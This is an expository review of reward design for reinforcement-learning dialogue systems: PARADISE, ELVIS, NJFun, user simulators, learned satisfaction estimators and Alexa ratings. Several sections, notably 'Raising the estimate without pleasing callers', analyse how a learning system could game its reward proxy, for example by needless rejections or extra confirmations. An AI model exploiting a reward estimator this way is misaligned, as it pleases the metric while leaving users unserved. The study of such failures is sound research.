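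The positive sign on rejections does little harm when the formula only predicts ratings, because rejections and poor recognition tend to occur together, as they did in the calls used to derive it. But a learning system will adopt whatever behavior raises its score. If it could decide when to reject what callers said, it might do so needlessly, because a one-standard-deviation increase in rejections adds more than half as much to the score as the same increase in task completion. ELVIS couldn't do this directly, since Walker had fixed its rule for rejecting speech. Still, a designer who turns regression weights into a reward assumes that raising a measure will raise satisfaction, while the regression only shows that the two were associated in past calls.

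### Longer calls and happier callers

ELVIS learned to use system initiative and to read out the first matching message. For summaries, the best policy was to give both sender and subject early in the call, then only the more useful of the two later. Walker simplified this by having ELVIS give only the more useful one throughout, because it couldn't track callers' progress through their tasks outside an experiment. Six new people then made 18 calls to the simplified system.

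| | Training, system initiative | Training, mixed initiative | All training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 28.9 | 25.0 | 27.5 | 31.7 |
| Thought they had completed the task | 87% | 80% | 85% | 94% |
| Recognition score | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Caller turns | 21.5 | 17.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |

Satisfaction rose from 27.5 to 31.7 out of a possible 40 (p = .047), even though the average call grew from 312 to 369 seconds. The baseline system chose at random, which is easy to beat. System initiative alone had averaged 28.9 in training, so about a third of the gain could have come from that choice.

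The improvement in ELVIS also probably did not come from a higher reward. Completion went up by nine percentage points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, which adds only 0.27 × 0.25 = 0.07 to the performance score. Recognition was slightly worse than in training, and the rejection rate was unchanged. Interruptions, which lower the score, rose from 3.7 to 7.8 per call, probably because callers were cutting off messages they didn't want to hear. The formula therefore predicts almost no improvement. Either the new policy pleased callers in ways the formula didn't measure, or these six people happened to give generous ratings.

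Walker argues that the choice of reward still mattered. People could finish the tasks with any version of ELVIS, so a system rewarded for task completion would have learned no difference between the options. The training calls don't fully support this, since more callers thought they had finished under system initiative than under mixed initiative. But that gap was seven points, a much weaker signal than the difference in recognition, which the PARADISE formula weights most heavily.

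The learned policy might not suit other conditions. All the callers were new to ELVIS, and Walker expected that regular users might come to prefer a different strategy, which would also change the performance function. The mailboxes held only a few messages. Callers could also interrupt the system while it read out the first match, and without that feature, reading it out might have been a poor choice.

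### NJFun and the measure it was trained on

A larger experiment at AT&T, with a system called NJFun, used task completion as the reward. NJFun was a telephone guide to things to do in New Jersey, and it needed an activity, a town and a time of day to search its database. *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Litman and colleagues, 2000) describes how the system learned when to ask open or direct questions and when to confirm callers' answers. It had 62 states, 42 of which offered a choice between two actions, so there were 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible policies.

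The states recorded details such as which item NJFun was asking about, the recogniser's confidence, and whether there had been trouble earlier in the call. In one call, NJFun opens with "How may I help you?" and the caller asks for wine tasting in Lambertville in the morning. The recogniser's confidence in the activity is high, and NJFun doesn't check it. It confirms the town, then the time, and reads out a winery. The reward is 0 at every step except the last, where it is 1.

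For the training calls, 54 AT&T employees tried six tasks with a version of NJFun that made its choices at random, and completed 311 calls. The designers had to make sure that any random sequence of choices would make sense to a caller. A call earned 1 if NJFun searched for exactly the right activity, town and time, and −1 otherwise. *Empirical Evaluation of a Reinforcement Learning Spoken Dialogue System* (2000), by the same researchers, says that satisfaction or sales figures could also serve as the reward, and leaves the choice to the designer.

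NJFun's learned policy starts with an open question and becomes more directive if it has to ask again. It mostly confirms when the recogniser's confidence is low, but the confidence level at which it stops confirming differs for the activity, the town and the time. ELVIS, in contrast, had learned to open a call with a directive question. An open question was less risky for NJFun because it could switch to direct questions if the open one failed, while ELVIS had to keep the same kind of initiative throughout the call.

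Another 21 employees then made 124 calls to NJFun with the learned policy.

| Measure | Range | Training | Test | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 | .059 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 | .029 |
| Recognition of the three details | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 | .038 |
| Good, so-so or bad call | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 | .42 |
| Easy to find the place | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 | .98 |
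| Knew what to say | 1 to 5 | 3.71 | 3.64 | .71 |
| NJFun understood | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 | .58 |
| Would use it regularly | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 | .55 |

The increase in reward corresponds to a rise in completion from 52% to 64%. The two related measures also improved, but none of the callers' own ratings changed significantly, and three of the five fell slightly. Callers gave fewer very good and very bad ratings than before, which Singh and colleagues could not firmly explain.

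Satisfaction may not have followed completion partly because callers couldn't see what NJFun had searched for. If it missed the town and searched the whole state, the call counted as a failure, but the caller might still hear about the right winery in a longer list. The uneven improvement may be another reason. Completion rose from 46% to 69% from the third task onwards, but fell from 66% to 55% on the first two tasks, when people were still getting used to the system. That drop could be due to chance. Singh and colleagues suspect the policy suits experienced users slightly better because four of every six training calls came from people who already had some practice.

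They also compared the learned policy with five standard ones. The training version had chosen at random, so some of its calls matched each policy all the way through. The average reward of those calls estimates how good the policy is. The learned policy averaged 0.67 over 12 calls. The best of the others, which always asked open questions and always confirmed, averaged 0.27 over 11 calls.

This comparison favours the learned policy, because the program chose it for doing well in these same training calls. With new callers it averaged 0.27, the same as the estimate for the best standard policy. NJFun could therefore roughly match a good designer's choice after 311 calls, without trying out one complete design after another. But with only 11 or 12 calls per estimate, the results don't show whether it learned anything better.

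### When the system can't be sure of the state

ELVIS and NJFun treated the recogniser's output as part of the state. If the recogniser returned "Trento" with high confidence, the system carried on as though the caller had said it. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, put recognition errors at 15% to 30% of words in places such as cars and public spaces. The system therefore has only partial information about what the caller wants.

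A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes this into account. The system keeps a probability for every state the conversation might be in, and together these probabilities make up its belief state. After each turn it updates them:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, b′(s′) is the new probability of state s′, a is the system's last action, and o is what the recogniser returned. Engelbrecht and colleagues used the same kind of calculation to follow users' opinions through a call, but in this case the hidden state is what the caller wants.

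Suppose a caller asks for Torino, but the system gives Trento a probability of 0.6 and Torino 0.4, and asks again. The recogniser's second result has a probability of 0.7 if the caller wants Torino and 0.3 if the caller wants Trento. The caller hasn't changed plans, so the new weights are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for Torino and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for Trento. Torino is now ahead, with a probability of 0.61. A system that kept only its best guess after the first turn would have discarded the evidence for Torino.

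The policy then chooses an action based on these probabilities, so it can learn to confirm when two cities are about equally probable and go ahead when one is much more probable than the others. Young and colleagues point out that this makes it useful for callers to repeat themselves. The right city's probability rises as long as it keeps appearing among the recogniser's guesses.

The disadvantage is the amount of computation. Even a moderately large system can have more than ten billion states, so researchers have to simplify, typically by reducing the belief state to between 5 and 25 features, such as the probability of the most likely city, and learning a policy for those. One such system needed about 100,000 conversations to train. At three calls per person, as in the ELVIS experiment, that would take more than 33,000 people, many of them talking to a system that didn't work well yet.

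### Practising on simulated callers

A user simulator, a program that plays the caller, can supply that many conversations. Researchers train it on recorded calls to predict what a person would say next. The dialogue system then practises with the simulator, trying different actions and keeping those that lead to higher rewards. Levin and colleagues had already trained a travel-planning system with a simulated user. According to Walker, the system learned to wait until it knew most of the caller's requirements before searching for flights.

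Simulators also let a system try moves that never occurred in the recordings. Schatzmann and colleagues note that collections of annotated calls typically had about a thousand conversations, while one research group was working with about 10⁸⁷ possible states. A system trained only on recordings cannot learn what would happen in most of those states. With a simulator, designers can also redefine the states and retrain without collecting new calls.

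A policy learned in this way is only as good as the simulated callers. They have to vary as much as real ones do, and each has to behave consistently within a call. If they are more patient than real people, the system may learn to ask too many questions. Simulated callers also normally exchange dialogue acts, such as "gives the destination", instead of speech, so the system can't learn about its voice or wording from them.

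A simulator trained to predict what callers say does not predict how satisfied they are. A researcher could score simulated calls with a PARADISE formula, but would first need ratings from real callers to estimate its weights. Some of the usual measures, such as whether callers think they completed the task, have no obvious equivalent in a simulation.

### A bonus for success and a charge for every turn

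Developers therefore usually set the reward themselves, in a form that a program can calculate for any simulated call:

Reward = bonus if the call succeeds − charge × number of turns

The bonus for success is large and the penalty for each turn is small. Schatzmann and colleagues explain that such a reward trains a system to reach the goal efficiently without anyone specifying how. Success is easy to check because the simulator starts each call with a known goal. The system receives part of the reward at every turn, since R in the equation for U is now the penalty instead of zero. It gains nothing by claiming not to understand, because each unnecessary rejection adds a turn and another penalty.

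PARADISE had used callers' ratings to estimate how much success and delay matter. With this reward, the designer had to assume their importance again.

The two dialogue managers from Turin show how much depends on this choice. With new callers, Agent A succeeded in 77.6% of calls and took 20 turns on average, while Agent B succeeded in 51.0% and took 11. With a bonus of 20 and a charge of 1 per turn, their average rewards are

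A: 0.776 × 20 − 20 = −4.5

B: 0.510 × 20 − 11 = −0.8

so B is better. With a bonus of 40, A gets 11.0 and B gets 9.4, so A is better. The two are equal at a bonus of about 34. For the laboratory's own staff, who did well with either agent, they are equal at about 75. A system trained on this reward would learn to behave like one agent or the other depending on a number that no caller had any part in choosing.

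A fixed penalty per turn also treats all turns alike. The system is penalized as much for asking for the city a fourth time as for reading out a useful flight, although callers surely feel differently about the two. In the Communicator trials, longer system turns were even associated with higher satisfaction.

The ELVIS results show how much such a reward can differ from callers' ratings. With a bonus of 20 and a penalty of 1 for each caller turn, the training calls would average 0.85 × 20 − 20.0 = −3.0, and the test calls 0.94 × 20 − 25.8 = −7.0. The new policy would have scored clearly worse, even though callers rated it higher. It would score better only if the bonus were above 64.

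The success bonus also depends on knowing the caller's goal, which a simulator or experimenter can supply but a public service usually can't. A system would need a different reward to keep learning from real calls.

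## Can the score itself be learned, so that users need not be asked?

A system that doesn't know what the caller wanted can ask afterwards whether the call succeeded, but many people hang up as soon as they have their information, and those who answer are often wrong. Researchers, many of them at Cambridge University, therefore trained programs to estimate the score. Some programs estimated whether a call had succeeded, and others how satisfying it had been.

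### How far callers' answers can be trusted

Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems*, had a system learn entirely from callers' answers. The system gave information about some 400 restaurants, pubs and bars in Cambridge. The callers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and each call had a set task, such as finding a pub that allowed children and had a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. Afterwards, callers pressed 1 if they thought they had succeeded and 0 if not. The system gained 20 points for a 1 and lost one point for each turn.

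Over 24 days, 252 people made 2,960 calls. Within 680 calls, the system went from choosing at random to doing about as well as one trained on a simulator. Its success rate then drifted up and down. From about the 1,500th call, callers' answers also stopped matching changes in the share of tasks actually completed. Gašić and colleagues could check completion because they had set the tasks.

| | Random system | System learning from callers | Simulator-trained system |
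|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Callers reported success | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Task fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Reported success when task was complete | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Reported success when task was incomplete | 26% | 57% | 68% |

About a third of the calls that users of the learning system reported as successful were incomplete. Gašić and colleagues conclude that once a system behaves sensibly, people find it harder to recognise failure and tend to report success.

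But the kind of failure probably changed too. A random system often fails to find a suitable pub at all, which any caller would notice, whereas a trained one may fail only because the caller forgot to ask for the postcode. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that paid callers depart from their task in this way at least 20% of the time, even though the system may have provided everything they asked for. In such cases the caller's "yes" is arguably a fairer score than the official "no". *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) mentions less innocent reasons for a wrong answer: paid callers worry about their payment, and real ones may not want to be impolite.

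Wrong answers make the system learn much less well. In a simulation by Gašić and colleagues, giving the system the wrong reward 30% of the time lowered its success rate much more than misunderstanding what users said up to 50% of the time. Random errors in the reward would average out over enough calls, but a few hundred calls are too few. A general tendency to report success wouldn't average out over any number of calls.

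*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction*, by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, describes a later experiment in which the system learned from a call only if the caller's answer agreed with the official result. Of 1,274 calls, 1,081 qualified. Learning was now smooth, and the policy trained on these real calls succeeded in 96.8% of test calls, against 93.5% for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated calls. But this method only works when the researchers know each caller's task.

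### A network that judges finished calls

Su, Vandyke and colleagues avoided this requirement by defining success as giving callers all the information they asked for, about a place that meets their criteria. A program can learn to judge this from the record of the call, but it needs reliably labelled examples. Simulated callers can supply these because, unlike paid callers, they never forget part of their task. Whether a simulated call achieved its goal therefore also shows whether the system provided everything requested.

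Their program is a recurrent neural network, which reads a call one exchange at a time and keeps a running summary. Its input for each exchange is 617 numbers, of which 575 describe the system's belief state and the rest describe what the caller most likely meant, what the system did, and how long the call has lasted. After the last exchange, the network outputs a probability that the call succeeded. The system again loses one point per turn, and it gets the bonus of 20 if the probability is above 0.5. After training on 18,000 simulated calls, the network correctly predicted success or failure for more than 93% of new simulated calls.

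Su and colleagues then trained two systems on Mechanical Turk callers, starting from random behaviour. One took its reward from the network and learned from 500 calls. The other took its reward from callers' answers, but only when they agreed with the official result, so it needed about 850 calls to get 500 usable ones. They trained three policies with each kind of reward and tested them on 300 further calls per system. Callers reported success in 89.5% of calls with the network-trained system and 84.9% with the other. The difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The network's clearer advantage is that it made every training call usable.

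### Asking only when in doubt

A network like this still needs a simulator or a large set of labelled calls. Gašić and colleagues had put several person-years into their simulator, and even a good one only approximates real callers. In *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016), Su, Gašić and colleagues instead let the system learn from callers how to score calls while it was learning how to talk to them. It asked callers for feedback only when it was unsure whether a call had succeeded.

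The method first turns each call, however long, into a list of 64 numbers called an embedding. Su and colleagues trained one neural network to compress calls into these numbers and another to reconstruct the calls from them, using 8,565 recorded calls and no ratings. Calls that unfold in similar ways get similar numbers.

A Gaussian process then predicts whether a new call succeeded, using the answers callers gave after similar calls. The influence of one call on another depends on the distance between their embeddings, d and d′:

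k(d, d′) = p² × exp(−‖d − d′‖² / 2l²)

The constant p sets the overall strength of the influence and l sets how quickly it fades with distance. Another term allows for careless answers, so that a single odd rating doesn't change the predictions much. The process produces an estimate μ, which is positive when success is more likely than failure, and a variance σ², which is large when it has seen few similar calls. Together they give

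P(success) = Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that μ is 1.5 for two calls. The first resembles many rated calls, so σ² is 0.5 and the probability of success is 0.89. The second is unusual, so σ² is 3 and the probability is 0.77. After the first 50 calls, the system asked the caller whenever the probability was between 0.15 and 0.85. It would score the first call as a success without asking, but ask the second caller. The answer would serve as the reward and improve later predictions.

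Su and colleagues compared four sources of reward, again with Mechanical Turk callers. The table shows how often callers reported success as training went on.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400–500 | Calls 500–850 |
|---|---|---|
| Callers' answers that agreed with the official result | 85.0% | – |
| Network trained on 1,000 simulated calls | 89.0% | – |
| All callers' answers | 90.7% | 87.1% |
| Gaussian process | 91.7% | 90.9% |

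At 500 calls, the last three were statistically indistinguishable. Over the next 350 calls, the Gaussian process did significantly better than using every answer, probably because it allowed for careless answers. It asked only about 150 questions in 850 calls, so more than 80% of callers didn't have to answer anything for the system to learn.

The experimenters still collected every caller's answers, so they could check the 2,096 calls that the Gaussian process had scored by itself across three training runs. It correctly identified practically all of the 1,892 calls that callers considered successful, but only 52% of the 204 that they considered failures, so nearly 100 failed calls earned the reward for success.

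That is only about 5% of the calls, and some of those callers may have answered carelessly. But nearly all the errors were in the same direction, and the method has no good way to find them, because it asks callers for feedback only when its prediction is uncertain. It therefore gets no feedback on failures that it classifies as successes with high confidence.

### Rewarding quality instead of success

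Su and colleagues acknowledge that a reward based mainly on task success may be too simple for many commercial services. Interaction Quality, the score from 1 to 5 that outside raters give after each exchange, covers more of what callers experience. A program can also estimate it without knowing the caller's goal.

In *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, Ultes, Miehle and Minker first tried this with simulated callers to the Let's Go bus service. The system received a bonus of 20 if the estimated quality at the end of the call was at least 4. It succeeded in 56.3% of calls, compared with 45.4% for a system rewarded for success, but the difference was not significant. Average estimated quality was only 2.0, so few calls can have earned the bonus.

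Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, in *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*, replaced this all-or-nothing bonus with a graded one:

Reward = 5 × (estimated quality − 1) − number of turns

Before the deduction for turns, a call scored 5 earns 20 points, a call scored 3 earns 10, and a call scored 1 earns none. The estimator was a support vector machine trained on 200 rated Let's Go calls. It used 16 measures, including the recogniser's confidence, whether the system was confirming something, and whether it had just repeated a question. None of these measures concerns buses, so Ultes and colleagues could use the same estimator for restaurants and hotels in Cambridge and San Francisco, and for a service that helped people choose a laptop.

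They trained each policy on 1,000 simulated calls and tested it on 100 more. The figures below are averages of their results for the five services.

| Misunderstandings | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality | Estimated quality, trained on success | Estimated quality, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 94% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 15% | 71% | 69% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 58% | 53% | 2.4 | 2.8 |

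The quality reward lowers task success only slightly when the system understands callers well, and more when it doesn't. Some drops are much larger than the averages suggest. With 15% misunderstandings, success at finding Cambridge hotels fell from 79% to 66%. The gains in estimated quality are hard to interpret because the same estimator provided both the reward and the final score, and a system trained to raise a score will usually raise it.

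A trial with real callers is better evidence, because the callers themselves rated their satisfaction. Ultes and colleagues had Mechanical Turk callers train systems for Cambridge restaurants with one of three rewards: success (callers' answers that agreed with the official result), estimated quality, or callers' own satisfaction on a six-point scale. All three rewards led to about the same success rate. Callers were slightly more satisfied with the systems trained on estimated quality or on callers' own ratings than with those trained on success. The differences were small and there were only two policies per reward, so this is weak support for the estimator.

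Ultes (2019), in *Improving Interaction Quality Estimation with BiLSTMs*, built a better estimator, a neural network that learns which earlier exchanges matter. He also confirmed that testing estimators on exchanges from the same calls as the training exchanges, as earlier studies had done, overstates their performance. The network's average recall (the share labelled correctly, averaged over the five scores) was 0.75 under that procedure but 0.54 on new calls. The older support vector machine's recall fell from 0.55 to 0.44.

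An estimator can be wrong fairly often and still be useful as a reward because, as *Ordinal Regression for Interaction Quality Prediction* (El Asri, Khouzaimi and colleagues, 2014) points out, it mainly has to put the system's choices in the right order. Ultes's network was within one point of the raters' score for 94% of exchanges, but a one-point difference in quality changes the reward by 5 points, as much as five turns.

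In simulations of the same five services, policies trained with the new estimator succeeded in 98%, 91% and 82% of calls at the three levels of misunderstanding, compared with 98%, 92% and 83% for policies trained on success. Estimated quality was about 0.2 points higher with the new reward, but this was again measured by the estimator itself. Ultes did not test these policies on people. He thought a different estimator was unlikely to change the earlier result with real callers.

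### When the estimator reads the words

Measures such as recogniser confidence aren't always available, because commercial speech recognisers often return only their best transcription and text chatbots have no recogniser. Rojas-Barahona (2021), in *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, therefore used a network that estimated Interaction Quality from the words alone. On recorded Let's Go calls, it was slightly more accurate than Ultes's network, with an average recall of 55% and a weighted kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.65 for Ultes's.

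Rojas-Barahona used its estimates in the same reward formula and trained policies on simulated callers, with no misunderstandings.

| Service | Success, trained on success | Success, trained on quality |
|---|---|---|
| Let's Go, four details needed | 99% | 99% |
| Let's Go, six details needed | 81% | 97% |
| Cambridge restaurants | 99% | 44% |

Unlike in Ultes's results, the quality reward led to much more success on the harder bus task than a reward for success itself. This may be because failed calls can get different quality scores. A system rewarded only for success gets no bonus for a call that almost worked, so it learns slowly when it rarely succeeds. With more than 1,000 training calls, the success-rewarded system might have caught up. The result comes from three training runs.

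The other difference is that the reward failed when Rojas-Barahona applied it to conversations about restaurants, where success averaged 44% and varied widely between runs. The network was trained on conversations about buses, and its scores apparently depended on their vocabulary. Ultes's measures, such as repeated questions, mean much the same in any service.

The more accurate estimator was therefore the worse reward in a new service. Accuracy on recorded calls measures how well an estimator scores conversations like those in its training data, but a learning system produces new kinds of conversations. Ultes and Maier (2021) had a similar problem in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*. They went back to the less accurate support vector machine because the performance of Ultes's own network dropped sharply when users behaved differently from those in the training calls.

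### Raising the estimate without pleasing callers

Every estimator makes mistakes, and a system that learns from one may find behaviour that earns high estimates without satisfying callers. The ELVIS formula had this weakness, since it gave higher scores to calls in which the system more often said it hadn't understood. An estimator of Interaction Quality could have similar weaknesses that are harder to spot, because it has no simple list of weights to inspect.

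Ultes and Maier's experiment shows where to look. They combined the two rewards:

Reward = w × 20 × S + (1 − w) × 5 × (estimated quality − 1) − number of turns

S is 1 if the call succeeds and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight on success. The policies were trained on simulated callers who volunteered less information than usual, with a 15% misunderstanding rate. Putting all the weight on quality instead of success lowered the success rate from 90% to 78% and raised estimated quality from 1.96 to 2.58.

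Ultes and Maier gave the policies 252 possible situations and recorded what each policy would do. In many of them, policies trained on quality confirmed what the caller had said, while those trained on success asked for a new detail. Ultes and Maier take this as a sign that confirming increases satisfaction.

That may be right, but one of the estimator's 16 inputs is whether the system is confirming something, which the system controls. The estimator may have learned that confirmations were common in good Let's Go calls, as they would be if the system mostly asked for confirmation when it had recognized plausible speech. In that case, adding confirmations would raise the estimate whether or not callers liked them. Walker had warned that confirming everything makes callers less satisfied. Ultes and Maier had no human ratings to tell these explanations apart, but planned to collect some.

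A sample call from the earlier trial with real callers raises the same suspicion. A system trained on estimated quality asks a caller to confirm that they want international food. The caller repeats "international". The system asks about the price, then asks again whether the caller wants international food. The estimator gave this call a 4. It counts a question as a repeat only if it is the same as the one just before it, so the second confirmation would not count. One call doesn't show that the system had learned to space out its repetitions, but the estimator would not have penalised it for doing so.

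In 2019, Ultes had two estimators and policies trained on each, but he scored each policy only with the estimator it was trained on. He could easily have scored it with the other estimator too, which might have given a lower score if the policy had learned to exploit the first one's mistakes. This check would have missed some problems, since both estimators were trained on the same 200 calls.

Simulated callers can't reveal this kind of exploitation, because they have no opinion of the call and get annoyed at a third confirmation or hang up only if someone has programmed them to. A simulation can show that success has fallen, as it did for Ultes and Maier, but it can't show that estimated quality has risen while real satisfaction has stayed the same.

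Training for too long on a simulator may also make a policy worse for real people. When Gašić, Breslin and colleagues increased training from 10,000 to 100,000 simulated calls, the success rate with real callers fell from 93.5% to 91.2%. The drop is small enough to be chance, but they suspected the policy had adapted too closely to the simulator.

The experiments with real callers are more reassuring. In both studies by Su and colleagues, callers reported at least as much success with final policies trained on rewards from an estimator as with those trained on rewards from callers. They should have reported less if the policies had learned to exploit the estimator. However, the policies had little room to do so, because they learned from at most 850 calls and chose among only 20 kinds of action, mostly asking, confirming and informing.

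Ultes and Maier also tried a partial safeguard, giving the bonus for quality only if the call succeeded. With a weight of 0.6 on success, 88% of calls succeeded either way, but estimated quality rose from 2.34 to 2.54. A system can't get this bonus for a pleasant call that fails, but it could still add needless confirmations to one that succeeds. A public service would also have to estimate success, and its estimator could make mistakes. The service could find some of these mistakes by asking a small random sample of callers, including those whose calls the estimator confidently scores as successful.

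## How is satisfaction measured when a conversation has no fixed task?

PARADISE measures task success with kappa, which requires an answer key. Nobody can write one for a chat about comic books. A request for gift ideas can't have one either, because one person wants three quick suggestions and another wants a detailed plan.

It may be unclear where one goal ends and the next begins. Someone who books cinema tickets, asks whether it will rain and orders a cab could have three goals, or the single goal of planning an evening out. In *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas, 2019), annotators marked where users of Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, turned to something new. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.16.

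Length is also hard to interpret. PARADISE counts it against a system, but the Alexa Prize, a competition in which university teams built chatbots for Amazon's devices, rewarded it. According to *Athena 2.0* (2021), the grand prize required conversations of at least 20 minutes with an average rating of 4 out of 5. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) analysed 378 conversations in which people asked language models for help with code, and found that satisfaction fell as conversations grew longer and turned to correcting errors. The extra turns were probably a result of failing code, since people whose code works have little reason to go on.

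### Finding the turns that failed

At Amazon, Bodigutla and colleagues had raters listen to recordings and score the Response Quality of each Alexa response from 1 (Alexa didn't understand the request) to 5 (it met the request completely and efficiently). A 4 meant Alexa did what the user wanted but gave unnecessary information or took extra turns. Raters could consider what the user did next, such as rephrasing the request. Unlike raters of Interaction Quality, they didn't have to keep track of how the conversation had gone so far.

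To compare the two methods, eight people pursued 30 set goals with Alexa. They rated each response by itself for half of the goals, and the conversation up to that point for the other half. Three outside raters then rated the first half using Response Quality, and three rated the second half using Interaction Quality.

| | Response Quality | Interaction Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between raters | 0.94 | 0.20 |
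| Correlation with users' own ratings | 0.76 | 0.32 |

Interaction Quality did much better on calls to the Let's Go bus service, where nearly every exchange serves one goal. The Interaction Quality guidelines tell raters to judge unrelated queries independently, but the Alexa raters couldn't agree on which queries were unrelated. Users also had trouble with running scores, and Bodigutla and colleagues had to leave out turns where users were unsure of their ratings.

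Ling, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *IQ-Net*, simplified the label to "defect" or "no defect" and collected it for hundreds of thousands of Alexa turns. IQ-Net is a neural network that reads a request, Alexa's response and the user's next request. In one of their examples, Alexa can't find "three little ducks" and the user then asks for "five little ducks", so the first turn was a defect. In another, Alexa plays "five little ducks" and the user asks for it again two minutes later, which is not a defect.

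The network also uses the user's behaviour, such as interruptions, commands to stop and the time between requests. Ling and colleagues left out the recogniser's confidence, which had been important in models of Interaction Quality, because its scale can shift when another team updates the recogniser.

IQ-Net labelled 85.8% of turns correctly, compared with 82.6% for boosted decision trees, an older method, given the same information. It found 80% of the defects, and 78% of the turns it flagged were defects. These figures imply that about a third of the turns were defects, so labelling every turn "no defect" would have been about 66% accurate. Removing the comparison between request and response lowered IQ-Net's accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, while removing the comparison between the two requests lowered it by 0.5. IQ-Net needs the next request to label a turn, so it is better suited to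 monitoring Alexa than to correcting a conversation that is going wrong.

Jiang and colleagues at Microsoft had also used behaviour to predict satisfaction with voice assistants. According to Ling and colleagues, the 2015 work built separate models for uses such as chat, the calendar and the weather. The models used clicks, the sound of the user's voice, and features of the requests and responses. Such models need ratings only for training, but building one for each use becomes impractical when an assistant has dozens of uses.

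### From turn scores to a rating of the conversation

Amazon also tried to predict how users would rate a whole conversation. Bodigutla and colleagues had five novices and five experienced Alexa users rate 1,042 conversations from 1 to 5. A model based on logs was 68% accurate at predicting whether a rating was at least 3. Adding the average estimated turn score raised accuracy to 79%, but the correlation with the exact ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. The test set had only about 100 conversations, so even the gain in accuracy is uncertain.

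An average counts every turn equally. Bodigutla, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations*, trained a neural network to learn how much weight to give each turn. They used 3,129 conversations on topics from music to restaurant bookings, keeping a tenth for testing. The network's predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with users' ratings, compared with 0.63 for the earlier method.

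The network gave failed turns only slightly more weight. In a 12-turn example from Bodigutla and colleagues, the weights range from 0.073 to 0.090, while equal weights would be 0.083. The weighted average of the estimated turn scores is 2.54, and the plain average is 2.65. Much of the improvement probably came from giving the network access to the words of the conversation, which raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.66 in a version without turn weights.

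In another printed example, Alexa fails to book a table at either of two restaurants and suggests no alternative. The network predicted a rating of 2.3, but the user generously gave a 4.

### Would you talk to it again?

In the Alexa Prize, people who asked Alexa to chat reached one of the competing chatbots at random, and Alexa asked them for a rating at the end. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) reports that users started more than a million conversations during one competition.

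*Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon, 2018) reports that users in 2017 were asked to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to speak with the bot again. This differs slightly from satisfaction, since someone can enjoy a chat without wanting another. Users rated fewer than half of the 2017 conversations.

The ratings were also mostly high. Liang, Zou and Yu (2020), in *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings*, studied 3,608 conversations about films with Gunrock, the chatbot that won in 2018, and found that 44% had the top rating. An expert read 50 of the top-rated conversations and gave 27 of them a 4 or less.

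Experts also compared about 400 pairs of conversations and chose the one in each pair that would make them more likely to come back if they were the user. Two experts agreed well with each other (kappa = 0.83) but often disagreed with the users' ratings.

| Gap between the two users' ratings | Pairs in which experts disagreed with the ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 45% |
| 2 points | 38% |
| 3 points | 22% |
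| 4 points | 16% |

Choosing at random would produce disagreement in half of the pairs, so a one-point gap between two users' ratings barely helps predict which conversation an expert would prefer. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) also reports a disparity between users' and an experienced researcher's ratings of 100 conversations from a later competition.

Liang and colleagues treat such disagreements as noise. They trained a model on users' ratings, removed the ratings that seemed unreliable, and predicted the experts' choices with 89.2% accuracy. But only the users had taken part in the conversations, and some of the removed ratings may have been honest reports from people with unusual tastes.

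### Length as a substitute for ratings

Walker returned to PARADISE with Harmon and other colleagues in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* (2021) to find out what predicted these ratings. They used about 32,000 rated conversations with Athena, one of the finalists. Kappa was no longer available, so they measured things like how much of the conversation was spent on each topic, how often users complimented or criticised Athena, and how long users' replies were. They left out conversations with fewer than five exchanges, many of which people had started by accident.

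The best model explained 13.5% of the variation in ratings, and a linear formula explained 7.4%. The formulas for the Communicator travel systems had explained 27% to 42%. Walker and colleagues suspect that ratings depended heavily on users' personalities and expectations. They also had no data on speech recognition errors, which had been among the best predictors in earlier PARADISE studies.

Conversation length was much easier to predict. A model using measures that would apply to any chatbot explained 86% of the variation in length. Walker and colleagues concluded that length may be a more reliable measure for training.

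However, the 86% may be misleading. Walker and colleagues expressed their measures as shares of the conversation to avoid revealing its length, but a share can still reveal it. If one exchange in 41 contains a compliment, the share is 1/41, and a flexible enough method can learn that this value means 41 exchanges. The 86% came from a random forest, which can learn such patterns, while linear regression on the same measures explained only 18%. Walker and colleagues tested removing some of the measures, but the remaining shares could still have revealed the length.

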